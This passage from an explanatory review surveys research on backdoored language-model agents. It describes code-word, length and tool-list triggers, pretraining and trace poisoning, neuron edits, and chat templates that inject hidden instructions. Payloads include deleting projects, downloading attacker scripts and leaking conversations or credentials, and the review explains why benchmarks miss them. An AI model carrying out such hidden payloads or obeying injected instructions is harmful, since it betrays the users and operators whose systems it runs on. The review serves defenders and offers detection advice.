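Results varied widely between repositories, which the averages don't show. At the 25% rate, the 4B model's backdoor fired in at least 90% of runs in one repository with every payload, and in none of the runs in another. The kind of file doesn't explain the difference. In two of the repositories, the agent found the code word by reading a file, yet the deletion payload succeeded every time in one and never in the other. A tester using the second repository could give this model the exact trigger 20 times and still miss the backdoor.

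The success rates count only runs in which the agent encountered the code word. In one repository, the 4B model with the start-up hook encountered it in only 11 of 20 runs. The best average in the table, 94.8%, corresponds to 85 successful attacks in 100 runs. The attack is still very effective, but it depends on what the agent opens.

Eleven of the twelve combinations in the table produced no false triggers in 100 runs without the code word, although zero in 100 rules out only rates above about 3%. The exception was the 9B model with the remote-control payload at the 50% rate, which fired in five of 20 such runs in one repository and in none in the other repositories.

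### Reasoning that names the trigger

In the poisoned examples, the model's written reasoning includes a note before the malicious call that the trigger is present, and a note afterwards that the payload has run. Syros and colleagues removed these notes and trained both models again with the same payload (the start-up hook) and 50% poison rate.

| Model | Test tasks | Attack success with the notes | Without the notes |
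|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Familiar | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| | Unfamiliar | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Familiar | 93.8% | 60.9% |
| | Unfamiliar | 84.1% | 0.0% |

Without the notes, the attack almost never worked in unfamiliar repositories. The backdoor still fired in the larger model on most familiar tasks, so that model had learned some link between the trigger examples and the payload. The link did not carry over to new settings.

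The experiment shows that the notes matter but doesn't establish why. A plausible explanation is that they split one hard step into two easy ones. The model first writes down a conspicuous fact about what it has just read, then makes a tool call it has already stated in its reasoning. Without the notes, it has to go straight from reasoning about the user's task to an unrelated command.

The researchers use the version without notes as a stand-in for *BadAgent* and conclude that the older method fails on modern reasoning models. This comparison is a little unfair because Wang and colleagues' sample training conversation does include a thought in which the model reports detecting the trigger, although as ordinary text rather than in a separate reasoning channel. The result is therefore better evidence about the notes than about *BadAgent*.

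This dependence helps a defender. If the harness saves the model's reasoning, the log of a triggered run will contain a mention of the trigger next to the malicious call, which would expose both the attack and its trigger. However, other studies have produced backdoored models whose reasoning looks harmless, so a defender cannot rule out a backdoor from the reasoning alone.

The trigger can also appear in the model's own reasoning. In *DarkMind*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) hid rules in the standing instructions of customised chatbots, such as those people publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. One rule makes the model subtract instead of add whenever an addition comes up in its working. The user's question need not contain a plus sign or anything else suspicious, so a filter that checks only requests would find nothing. Guo and colleagues report success rates above 93.8% in several kinds of reasoning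 task with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. But they did not change any weights, and the payload was a wrong answer, not a tool call, so *DarkMind* does not show that fine-tuning can hide such a rule in an agent's weights.

### One tool and three harnesses

The list of available tools is part of the context even when the agent doesn't use them. Syros and colleagues used this to tie a backdoor to a single product. They chose CronList, a tool that Claude Code offers and the other harnesses in the study don't, and trained the models so that the backdoor fired only if the context contained both the code word and CronList. The training data also included examples with just one of the two, in which the agent behaved normally.

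| Test condition | 4B attack success | 4B false triggers | 9B attack success | 9B false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with CronList | 62.8% | 0% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Code without CronList | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Pi, another harness | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |

With the code word present, neither model made the malicious call unless CronList was on the tool list. The false-trigger columns cover runs without the code word. In a few of those, the 9B model made the malicious call, even without CronList. If each figure comes from 100 runs, as in the main tests, the last two figures represent one run and two runs.

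Claude Code comes with roughly 40 tools, and the researchers cut these down to a small subset to keep their test agents light and comparable. Anyone who does the same when checking a suspect model might unknowingly remove half of the trigger. A test is more informative if it uses the same harness and tools that the organisation will run.

By contrast, an attacker who wants as many victims as possible aims for a backdoor that works in any harness. The researchers took models trained only on Claude Code recordings, with the code word alone as the trigger, and ran them unchanged in two other harnesses.

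| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

The backdoor carried over to both Pi and Codex, but less well to Codex. Syros and colleagues think this is because Pi's terminal tool closely resembles Claude Code's, while Codex's requires the model to write commands in a different form. When the models produced the payload, it was nearly always correct, so changing the harness mainly affected whether they produced it.

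The results again varied widely by repository. In one repository, the 4B model succeeded in every run under Claude Code and in none under Pi or Codex. Switching harness therefore lowers the risk from this kind of backdoor on average, but not reliably enough to serve as a defence.

### Why this looks harder than the date backdoor

In the date experiments, about 1,000 poisoned conversations were usually enough for near-perfect success. *Kerkoporta* needed written acknowledgements in the reasoning and still fell short of that level with about 1,200 examples. It also needed a round of reinforcement learning to repair the damage poisoned fine-tuning did to the models' ordinary programming ability.

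Part of the gap comes from differences in the test tasks. *SilentCall* drew its test conversations from the same pool as its training data, so the fair comparison is with *Kerkoporta*'s results on familiar tasks. On those tasks, about 600 poisoned examples took five of six models past 90% success, whereas no model in *SilentCall* reached 90% with fewer than 750. By this measure, the code word was no harder to teach than the date. 600 examples were too few only on unfamiliar repositories, and nobody has tested the date-triggered models in a comparable way.

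Two other differences probably matter, though this is inference. First, the tasks are longer. A date always appears in the system message, while the code word is one string in one of many tool results, and the model has to notice it and then return to the user's work. Second, the models write reasoning before they act, so the trigger has to influence the call despite the text in between. The experiment without the notes supports this second point, but it does not compare a reasoning model with one that doesn't reason. The two studies also use different models, payloads and harnesses, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributes.

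Low poison rates failed in *Kerkoporta*, but that would hinder only someone who can add just a few examples to another developer's dataset.

### Length as a trigger

A trigger can also be a property of the whole input, such as its length. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave once the input exceeds a certain number of tokens. The input contains no suspicious words, and a long enough conversation can reach the threshold, so the victim can activate the backdoor through ordinary use, as with a date trigger.

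Language models can learn to respond to the length of an input because they need to know the order of words. Most current models encode the distance between each pair of tokens, and a longer input contains larger distances. To test whether a model was using these distances, Wen and colleagues took one trained to give a fixed answer to inputs of 90 tokens or more and gave it texts of 30 to 60 tokens. Shifting every position by the same amount did not change how often it gave that answer. When they tripled the distances between tokens without changing the text, the model gave the fixed answer every time.

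Most of the experiments involved classifying text, where 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%. The experiments also included one tool call, an email that sends the conversation so far to the attacker.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Email containing the actual conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| Over 700 tokens | 32 | 75% |

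An attempt counted as a success if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the real conversation, so the table does not show that the model copied the whole conversation. The researchers call the result a proof of concept. The threshold is low for an agent, since a harness's instructions and tool descriptions alone may exceed 700 tokens. A practical attack would need a much higher threshold, which the researchers did not test.

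A length trigger does not switch on at an exact length, and testers can exploit this weakness. In another experiment, models learned to reveal their standing instructions for inputs of 64 tokens or more. They already did so in 15% of trials at 60 tokens and 55% at 63, and reached 100% only at 67. Wen and colleagues note that testers who suspect such a trigger can give the model similar requests at different lengths and watch for a sudden change in behaviour. Testing an agent this way requires some long sessions, because a set of short tasks may never reach the threshold.

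Length can also be combined with a code word, so that the backdoor activates only when the input is long enough and contains the word. At first the model relied too much on the word and activated on short inputs as well. It learned to require both conditions only after the researchers added more harmless examples close to the length threshold. Combined triggers seem to need more careful training, both here and in the CronList case. They are also harder to find by testing, because varying one condition at a time may never activate the backdoor.

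### How long a trigger lasts

Text that enters an agent's context at one step can influence many later ones. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for studying this. The framework divides an agent's work into planning, memory and tool use, lets a researcher attack one of the three, and records the whole run. The abstract reports that, in GPT-based agents, "trigger persistence" was 43.58% for planning, 77.97% for memory and 60.28% for tool use.

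The table containing these percentages shows that they are average attack success rates, not measures of how long a trigger lasts. The planning figure averages the results of one attack, BadChain, on three kinds of task with two GPT models. The tool figure averages two attacks with very different success rates, such as 86.71% and 3.70% on programming tasks with GPT-4o mini. The ranking of the three stages therefore depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose to represent each stage.

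In the GPT experiments, Feng and colleagues altered the plans, retrieved documents or tool results that the models received while running, but did not retrain the models. This is closer to prompt injection and memory poisoning, so the GPT results are not evidence about backdoors in model weights either.

Their explanation for the strength of the memory attacks is still plausible: an agent may retrieve the same poisoned entry repeatedly, each time putting the trigger back into its context. Memory could also make a backdoor in the weights more effective, since a code word saved there would outlast the task in which the agent first read it. To measure persistence properly, a study would have to record how long after its first appearance a trigger can still set off the payload, in steps or sessions.

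## Where a backdoor can enter the supply chain

Several parties usually handle an open-weight model before an organisation runs it. A developer trains it on text that strangers wrote, another company may fine-tune it, and a volunteer often compresses it and uploads the file that people download. An attacker can plant a backdoor at any of these steps, which differ in how much the attacker has to control and how much evidence remains for the organisation to inspect.

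| Entry point | What the attacker must control | What an adopter could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Web text used for pretraining | Pages that a developer's crawler will collect | The pretraining text, if the developer publishes it |
| Recordings of agents at work | Part of the dataset, or a web page or tool that the recorded agent uses | Every recorded tool call, if the dataset is available |
| A fine-tune or adapter | The training run, or part of its data | The publisher, the declared base model and any published training data |
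| Direct weight edits | Write access to a copy of the weights | Differences from the official weights |
| A re-packaged quantized copy | An account that people download models from | The official weights, from which the adopter can make a new copy |
| The chat template | The same kind of account | The whole template, which is readable text |

### Rules planted in web text

An attacker can poison pretraining data without access to the developer by getting pages into the training text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether such pages can make a finished agent run an attacker's command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, using the design of the Qwen3 family. They trained each one on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, and 0.1% of that text was poison, or about half a million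 short documents.

The researchers then turned each model into a terminal agent using only clean data. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to chat and write shell commands. Next, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, to make it prefer safe replies. Finally, they used GRPO to reward it for solving terminal tasks. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so they have open-ended control over the machine even though the command in the weights is fixed.

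Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. A declaration states the rule in ordinary prose. For example, a programmer's note on a routine fix mentions that a hook at a certain file path now runs the command. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both kinds on 10,000 technical topics, in styles such as forum answers and manual pages.

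They also compared two triggers. The rare string is ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read them. The ordinary trigger is any file path that includes the name "anthropic". Such paths could appear in everyday work on that company's machines, so the attacker would not have to place the trigger. The table gives the results for declarations after all the clean training, with the range across three training runs in brackets.

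| Trigger | Model size | Prompts with the command in at least one of 32 attempts | Single attempts with the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0–1.7%) |
| | 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| | 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0–0.2%) |
| | 1.7B | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0–1.1%) |
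| | 4B | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

The headline figures for the 4B model, 92.7% and 10.5%, are the shares of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled replies contained the command. The researchers justify this measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for judging the danger over months of use, but the chance that a single triggered request produces the command is lower, at 50.9% for an ordinary path and 1.8% for the rare string.

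The two columns also show that some prompts produce the command much more often than others. If every rare-string prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, roughly 40% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes are concentrated in a minority of prompts. Someone who tested only one prompt, even many times, could easily never see the command.

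These rates are the share of replies that contained the command, which the researchers did not run. A second model judged that 98.5% of the ordinary-path commands in a sample would have worked. Each test was a single request and a single reply, so the study did not test long tasks with many tool calls.

### What survived the clean training

Immediately after pretraining, the 4B models rarely produced the command when given the rare string. With ordinary paths, the average was 30.2% on the 32-attempt measure, but the three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85%. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and stayed close to that after DPO (91.3%) and GRPO (92.7%). Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the chat format, which a model learns only during fine-tuning. A test of the base model could therefore miss a backdoor that appears after an honest developer fine-tunes it. None of these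 training stages was intended to remove a backdoor.

Demonstrations survived much less well. In the 4B model, their success rate was 3.2% for ordinary paths and 0% for the rare string, again counting any success in 32 attempts. The fine-tuning attacks triggered by dates and code words also used demonstrations, but worked very well. The difference is probably timing, since those attackers taught the behaviour late, in the format the model would use, whereas here a large amount of clean conversation came afterwards. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chats overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but not a "belief" about what a path requires. They did not test this directly, and the declarations also came in more styles than the demonstrations (50 against 20).

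The comparison between triggers is less fair than it appears in the table. The ordinary-path prompts are setup requests. In one of them, the user asks the agent to use a remote setup script because the local files are out of date, so downloading and running a script is a natural response. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download, install or set things up. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from how well the payload suits the request. The figure for an agent asked only to list the files in such a folder could be much lower.

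Hu and colleagues report no test of the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so the model might produce the attacker's command for many setup requests that mention a path, whatever the name in it. The poison clearly caused the behaviour, since models trained without it never produced the command. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of replies to ordinary shell tasks without a trigger. Paths absent from the poison worked as well as familiar ones after fine-tuning (92.0% against 92.2%), which rules out memorised paths.

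Attack success rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of poisoned data, so the amount doesn't explain the increase. With ordinary paths as the trigger, the attack succeeded more often in every 4B run than in any 1.7B run. The ranges for the rare string overlap, so the evidence there is weaker. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. This is possible, but the trend covers less than a sevenfold range of sizes, and the agents tested were weak. On shell command tasks without triggers, the poisoned 4B models matched the reference answer exactly only 11.5% of the time, about the same as the unpoisoned model's 11.9%.

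### How few documents are enough

Half a million documents is a lot for one attacker to publish, so the results with fewer poisoned documents matter. In the run that poisoned 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the 4B model still produced the command on about 14 of 1,000 prompts containing the rare string (1.4%). It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor had survived. However, the command appeared in only 22 of the 32,000 replies to prompts with the trigger (0.07%).

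This result and the one for 50,000 documents each come from a single training run. The 50,000-document run did slightly worse, at 0.8% of prompts, despite having twenty times as much poison. At the full dose, runs that differed only in their random seed ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so the order of the two low-dose results means little. The paper's abstract is also easy to misread, because it puts the 92% figure for ordinary paths in the same sentence as the 0.0005% dose, which was tested with the rare string.

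The researchers tested ordinary paths as the trigger with 250 poisoned documents at all three model sizes and with 2,500 at the two smaller ones. None of those five models produced the command after full training. The 4B model has no ordinary-path result between 250 documents and half a million. So nobody knows how many poisoned documents an attacker needs for ordinary paths, the more worrying trigger.

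With 250 poisoned documents, all five of Hu and colleagues' models scored zero on both triggers, whereas Souly and colleagues found that about 250 were enough at every model size they tried. The tasks were very different, however. Souly and colleagues' models only had to produce gibberish after a trigger, and were tested without first being converted into agents. To download a script, Hu and colleagues' models had to reproduce an exact address, in a tool-use format that did not appear in the poisoned documents, after three stages of other training. Agents may also need a roughly constant number of documents across model sizes, only a larger one, but Hu and colleagues' single runs are too noisy to tell.

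Adopters can rarely check any of this, because most developers of open-weight models do not publish their pretraining text, and few adopters could search it if they did. Developers are better placed to check. Hu and colleagues doubt that filters would catch the poisoned documents, because declarations read like ordinary technical prose and an ordinary path does not look suspicious. But a model cannot learn an address it has never seen, so the poisoned documents must repeat the attacker's address. A developer could count how often commands that download and run scripts point to the same obscure address. This should work far better against half a million poisoned documents than against 2,500, but Hu and colleagues did not test it.

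### Recordings of agents at work

Developers often improve agents by fine-tuning them on traces, which are recordings of a model browsing the web or using tools. *Silent Sabotage* shows that modifying 5% of the traces can make the resulting agent leak confidential user information whenever a tool or web page displays a trigger. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, an account of research by Boisvert and colleagues, reports that modifying only 2% caused the leak in more than 80% of triggered tasks. The two attacks are so similar that these may not be independent findings. Neither percentage is a safe limit, because the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share.

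Boisvert and colleagues point to shared datasets and crowdsourced fine-tuning projects as places where an attacker could contribute. An attack through a hostile web page or tool also requires the recorded agent to follow the malicious text, because otherwise its trace won't contain the behavior the attacker wants a model to learn. Keeping only traces in which the agent completed its task will not remove a payload that runs alongside the requested work.

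Traces are still much easier to inspect than web text. They contain explicit tool calls in a fixed format, and a fine-tuning set may hold thousands of examples instead of many millions. A developer can list every outside address, every command that reads credentials and every action unrelated to the user's request. The search has to cover the tool calls as well as the closing replies. Adopters can run the same search if the publisher releases the traces, but otherwise they are relying on the publisher to have done it.

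### Fine-tunes and adapters

A malicious publisher, like the attacker in the date experiments or in those of Syros and colleagues, can plant a backdoor without getting poisoned data into someone else's training run, but has to persuade people to download the model. This is easier if the model does something useful.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft, brought this risk to a wider audience of security teams. It discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. Amanda Minnich, Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi worked on both this publication and *Kerkoporta*, so an adopter should not count the two as separate confirmations.

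A poisoned dataset and a poisoned checkpoint leave different evidence. A reviewer who has the dataset can read the examples that teach the payload. A reviewer who has only the checkpoint can compare it with the base model, but this helps little because ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights throughout the model. The publisher can describe the training data, but that description is weak evidence when the publisher is the suspected attacker.

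An adapter published as a separate file is slightly easier to check for a backdoor, because the adopter knows which base model to use and can compare its tool calls with and without the adapter. The comparison still needs a prompt that contains the trigger, and it is harder if someone has merged the adapter into the model and published only the result.

### A backdoor in seven neurons

The attacks described so far all change what a model learns in training. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that an attacker can instead rewrite a handful of neurons in a finished model. This Microsoft paper is the source of the press reports about "sleeper agents" made by editing fewer than ten neurons. The central idea of the method, called Lazarus, came from an AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, in February 2026.

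A neuron here is a small unit in one of the model's feed-forward layers. At each token, the layer receives a list of numbers h that summarises the context so far. Neuron n computes an activation, and the layer adds up the neurons' contributions:

aₙ(h) = silu(gₙ · h) × (uₙ · h)

output = Σₙ aₙ(h) dₙ

The lists gₙ, uₙ and dₙ are the neuron's weights. The function silu is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so gₙ acts as a gate that controls when the neuron is active. The list dₙ determines what the neuron then adds, and in the last layer that addition directly makes some next tokens more likely than others.

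Zeng and colleagues inserted a backdoor by editing neurons in a model's last layer, where they found more than enough that could be silenced with almost no effect on the model's ordinary predictions. Each edited neuron activates only after the trigger and the earlier part of the payload, and then favours the next payload token. The first neuron produces the first token, which becomes part of the context and activates the second neuron, so a payload of seven tokens takes about seven neurons. This limits the length of the command but not the damage it can do, because a short command can fetch a long script.

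The table shows results for a trigger in the agent's observations, meaning text that turns up during the task.

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used to fit the edit | Triggered recordings in which the model predicted the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The edited models never predicted the payload in recordings without the trigger. The Nemotron test included 2,169 such recordings, which rules out false-trigger rates above about 0.14%.

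These figures are weaker evidence of a practical threat than they appear, because the researchers measured success by replaying recorded sessions. At each step, they supplied the correct beginning of the payload and checked whether the model predicted the next token. The payload was also a harmless command that prints a short message. A real attack has to produce a complete tool call in the format of the victim's harness. When Zeng and colleagues required that of Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate was 75% and 26% in two harnesses whose formats they had used to fit the edit, and 40% in a third whose format they had not used. They used few examples per format and think more would help. As a next step, they propose tests in which the triggered model generates and acts freely.

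Still, the method makes an attack considerably easier because it needs no large training run. For one model, 23 examples were enough, seven of them with the trigger. The attacker needs write access to the weights before the victim deploys them. A stranger who re-uploads an open model has that access, and so does an employee of a company that sells the use of a closed model, whose weights customers cannot inspect.

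The simplest check is to compare a model's weights with the official release. A file presented as an unmodified release should match the original exactly. For modified models, Zeng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, whereas their edit changes a few weights by a lot. Comparison doesn't help if an insider made the edit before the first release, because no clean original exists outside the company. Someone then has to examine the weights without a clean copy to compare them with. Microsoft reports in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) that advanced AI agents can find these anomalous edits.

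송 (2026) wrote in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*, a Korean news report published two days after Microsoft's announcement, that nobody had observed real-world abuse of the method. This is only mildly reassuring, because an unnoticed attack would also produce no reports.

### Re-packaged quantized copies

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so that a large model fits on a smaller machine. The developer often publishes only the full-size weights, and volunteers make the quantized versions that people run. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, across about 180,000 repositories.

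Whoever makes such a copy can change anything in it, whether by fine-tuning the model, editing some neurons, or altering a part of the file other than the weights. The uploader's only real obstacle is attracting downloads, and people tend to treat a high download count as a sign of safety. According to Zeng and colleagues, researchers at Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B in 2023 to assert a chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. It was altered only to produce false text, but a model altered to make a malicious tool call could be distributed the same way.

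Quantization rounds nearly all of a model's weights, so a quantized file never matches the official weights number for number, and tampering is harder to spot than in a full-size copy. The adopter can avoid this problem by downloading the official weights and quantizing them in-house with a trusted tool. This removes the volunteer from the chain, but any backdoor in the official weights may survive quantization.

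If that is impractical, a digital signature can at least show who made the file and whether anyone has changed it since. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records that also list a model's origins and later modifications. They add that a signature does not establish that a model is safe. A malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model.

### The chat template

A GGUF file also contains a small program called a chat template. A language model reads one long stream of tokens, and the template arranges the system message, the user's requests and the model's earlier replies into the layout the model learned in training. The template runs every time the model produces a reply. Most templates use Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, so a template can treat some conversations differently from others.

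Fogel and colleagues used this to build a backdoor without touching the weights. If T(m) is the text that the original template makes from a conversation m, the altered template produces

T′(m) = hidden instruction + T(m), if the latest user message contains the trigger phrase

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The hidden instruction goes before the operator's system message, where models tend to treat it as authoritative. Without the trigger, the model receives the same input as before, so the attack cannot change its answers or benchmark scores. Backdoors in the weights preserve the model's normal behavior only approximately.

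The researchers tested 18 models from seven families in four inference engines, the programs that run models. With the trigger present, one attack cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, and another made models include the attacker's web address in over 80% of cases. They then ran 3,868 episodes on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. The altered templates redirected the agents' tool calls and bypassed every prompt-injection defence they tested from those benchmarks. The attack also led to stolen credentials and poisoned code in deployments of real agent software, BrowserUse and OpenHands.

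Those defences failed because the template adds the instruction as it assembles the model's input, after a filter has checked the user's message or a tool result and found only harmless text. Hugging Face's automated security scans did not flag the altered files either. Such scanners mostly look for files that run dangerous code when loaded, whereas these templates use ordinary features of the template language to add a few sentences.

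The rule is stored in the template, not in the model's weights, so examining the weights will not reveal it and further training is the wrong repair. Replacing the template removes the attack completely. An investigator who ignores the template could wrongly blame the model's developer. The experiments used trigger phrases in the user's message, but templates also handle the system message and usually the list of tools, so a date or a particular tool could presumably serve as a trigger in the same way.

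The template is also the easiest entry point to inspect. A casual reader might overlook fewer than ten added lines in a template of several hundred, but comparing it with the developer's official template reveals them immediately. Many inference engines also let the operator supply a separate template, which replaces the one in the file. An operator can check a running agent by logging the final text that the engine passes to the model. A log of the harness's messages won't contain the hidden instruction, because the template adds it after the harness sends them.

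## Why good benchmark scores do not rule out a backdoor

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Many people choose an open-weight model by its benchmark scores, which are a reasonable guide to how well it does the tested work. They are very little help in judging whether the model has a backdoor, because each score is an average over test items that rarely contain the trigger.

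### What the average leaves out

Suppose a share q of a benchmark's items contain the trigger. Write A₀ for the model's average score on items without it and A₁ for its average on items with it. The overall score is

score = (1 − q)A₀ + qA₁ = A₀ − q(A₀ − A₁)

If no benchmark item contains the trigger, the score depends only on how well the model performs without it. Two models that perform equally well without the trigger then get the same score, even if one deletes the user's project whenever the trigger appears.

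Adding a few triggered items to a benchmark does little to reveal a backdoor. The table gives the expected score on a 1,000-item benchmark for a model that gets 80% without the trigger, assuming the payload appears on every triggered item.

| Items with the trigger | Payload ends the task | Payload runs alongside the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.00% | 80.00% |
| 1 | 79.92% | 80.00% |
| 32 | 77.44% | 80.00% |
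| 1,000 | 0% | 80.00% |

If a model scores 80% on a 1,000-item benchmark, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so its score could easily differ by more than a point on another equally hard set of questions. Each item that contains the trigger lowers the expected score by at most 0.08 points. About 32 items would need the trigger for the expected drop to reach two standard errors.

The right-hand column matters more for agents. A payload that runs alongside the requested work leaves A₁ equal to A₀, so the score stays the same however many items contain the trigger. An evaluator could put a 2026 date in every system message, set off the date backdoor throughout a benchmark of terminal tasks, and still record 80%. This assumes scoring depends only on whether the agent did the task. A benchmark that compares the agent's calls with a reference list might deduct marks for an unexpected upload.

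Many well-known benchmarks give the model no tools, so a tool-call payload cannot run. Of the 18 benchmarks in *SilentCall*, only GTA and τ²-Bench test tool use.

### Poisoned models on ordinary tests

The calculation does not show that poisoning leaves A₀ unchanged. Poisoned training alters the weights, which could also affect the model's ordinary behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues measured this by running those 18 benchmarks on the original, matched clean and poisoned models. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, programming, common sense, tool use and safety.

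| Average score on 18 benchmarks | Original model | Matched clean model | Poisoned models (range of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5–46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4–56.1 |

The poisoned 8B models scored between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original. The poisoned 4B models lost about six points, but the matched clean model lost seven, so an adopter could not treat the drop as a sign of poisoning. Fine-tuning a small model on a narrow set of software conversations evidently reduces its general ability, whether or not the data is poisoned.

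Some large differences between the poisoned and clean models do not show up in the averages. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, the 4B model scored 30.0% after poisoned fine-tuning and 11.1% after clean fine-tuning. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the poisoned 4B model scored 56.6% against the clean model's 67.3%, and the poisoned 8B model scored 69.5% against 74.2%. Pallakonda and colleagues ran about 10,000 HellaSwag questions, so an unlucky choice of questions does not plausibly explain the HellaSwag gaps.

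These gaps do not establish that poisoning changes benchmark scores in a recognisable way, because the researchers trained only one clean model of each size, and another clean run might have scored differently. The poisoned models also trained for longer. Both kinds of model made two passes through their data, but the poisoned dataset was twice as large, so the poisoned models trained for 398 steps and the clean ones for 200. The longer training might explain the HellaSwag gap. Training several clean models for 398 steps would help to show whether poisoning caused the gaps.

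Other attacks also stay hidden on ordinary inputs. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained on poisoned web text produced the payload on 0.0% of clean prompts. Feng and colleagues concluded from attacks on four kinds of agent that strong performance on clean inputs does not imply robustness.

### Repairing the score after poisoning

An attacker can also train a model further to repair any damage to its scores. Syros and colleagues did this with the models that respond to a code word in a repository. After poisoned fine-tuning, they gave each model a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks. They tested the models on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of terminal tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problems from Python projects.

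| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | does not apply |
| 4B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, plus 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | does not apply |
| 9B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, plus 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

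Fine-tuning on poisoned data lowered the models' benchmark scores by 4.8 to 6.9 points. Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning similar models on clean data lowered scores by about five points, so a drop of this size is not a sign of poisoning.

The 4B model then recovered most of its loss on SWE-bench Verified and overtook the original on TerminalBench-Lite. The reported averages and timeout counts suggest that each TerminalBench-Lite score comes from little more than 100 runs, so the 4.6-point lead is about five tasks and could be chance. The reinforcement learning also used the same harness as the benchmarks, which may have helped the model with that harness in particular. The original model might have scored even higher with the same extra training, but the researchers did not train it that way for comparison.

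The 9B model barely recovered: after 22 steps of reinforcement learning, it was 4.4 points below the original on TerminalBench-Lite and 7.0 points below on SWE-bench Verified, where the training had made no difference. For this model, the researchers' statement that reinforcement learning recovers "most or all" of the loss depends on leaving out runs that hit the time limit. Without those runs, the model scored 57.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 57.8% on TerminalBench-Lite, compared with the original's 59.2% and 51.3%.

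Poisoned fine-tuning doubled the number of 9B runs that timed out on SWE-bench Verified, from 46 to 92. Syros and colleagues suspect that the models learned to reason at length from the larger model whose work they imitated. Excluding timeouts helps explain the fall in score, but it also removes a different set of tasks for each model. An adopter who has to wait for the agent would care about the score with timeouts included, and might reject this 9B model for being slow. That would avoid the backdoor only by luck, because the slowness doesn't indicate that there is one.

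*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a result from Boisvert and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on clean tasks improved an agent's performance but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged. A higher score for a newer version of a model is therefore no evidence that its backdoor is gone.

### The TruthfulQA warning sign

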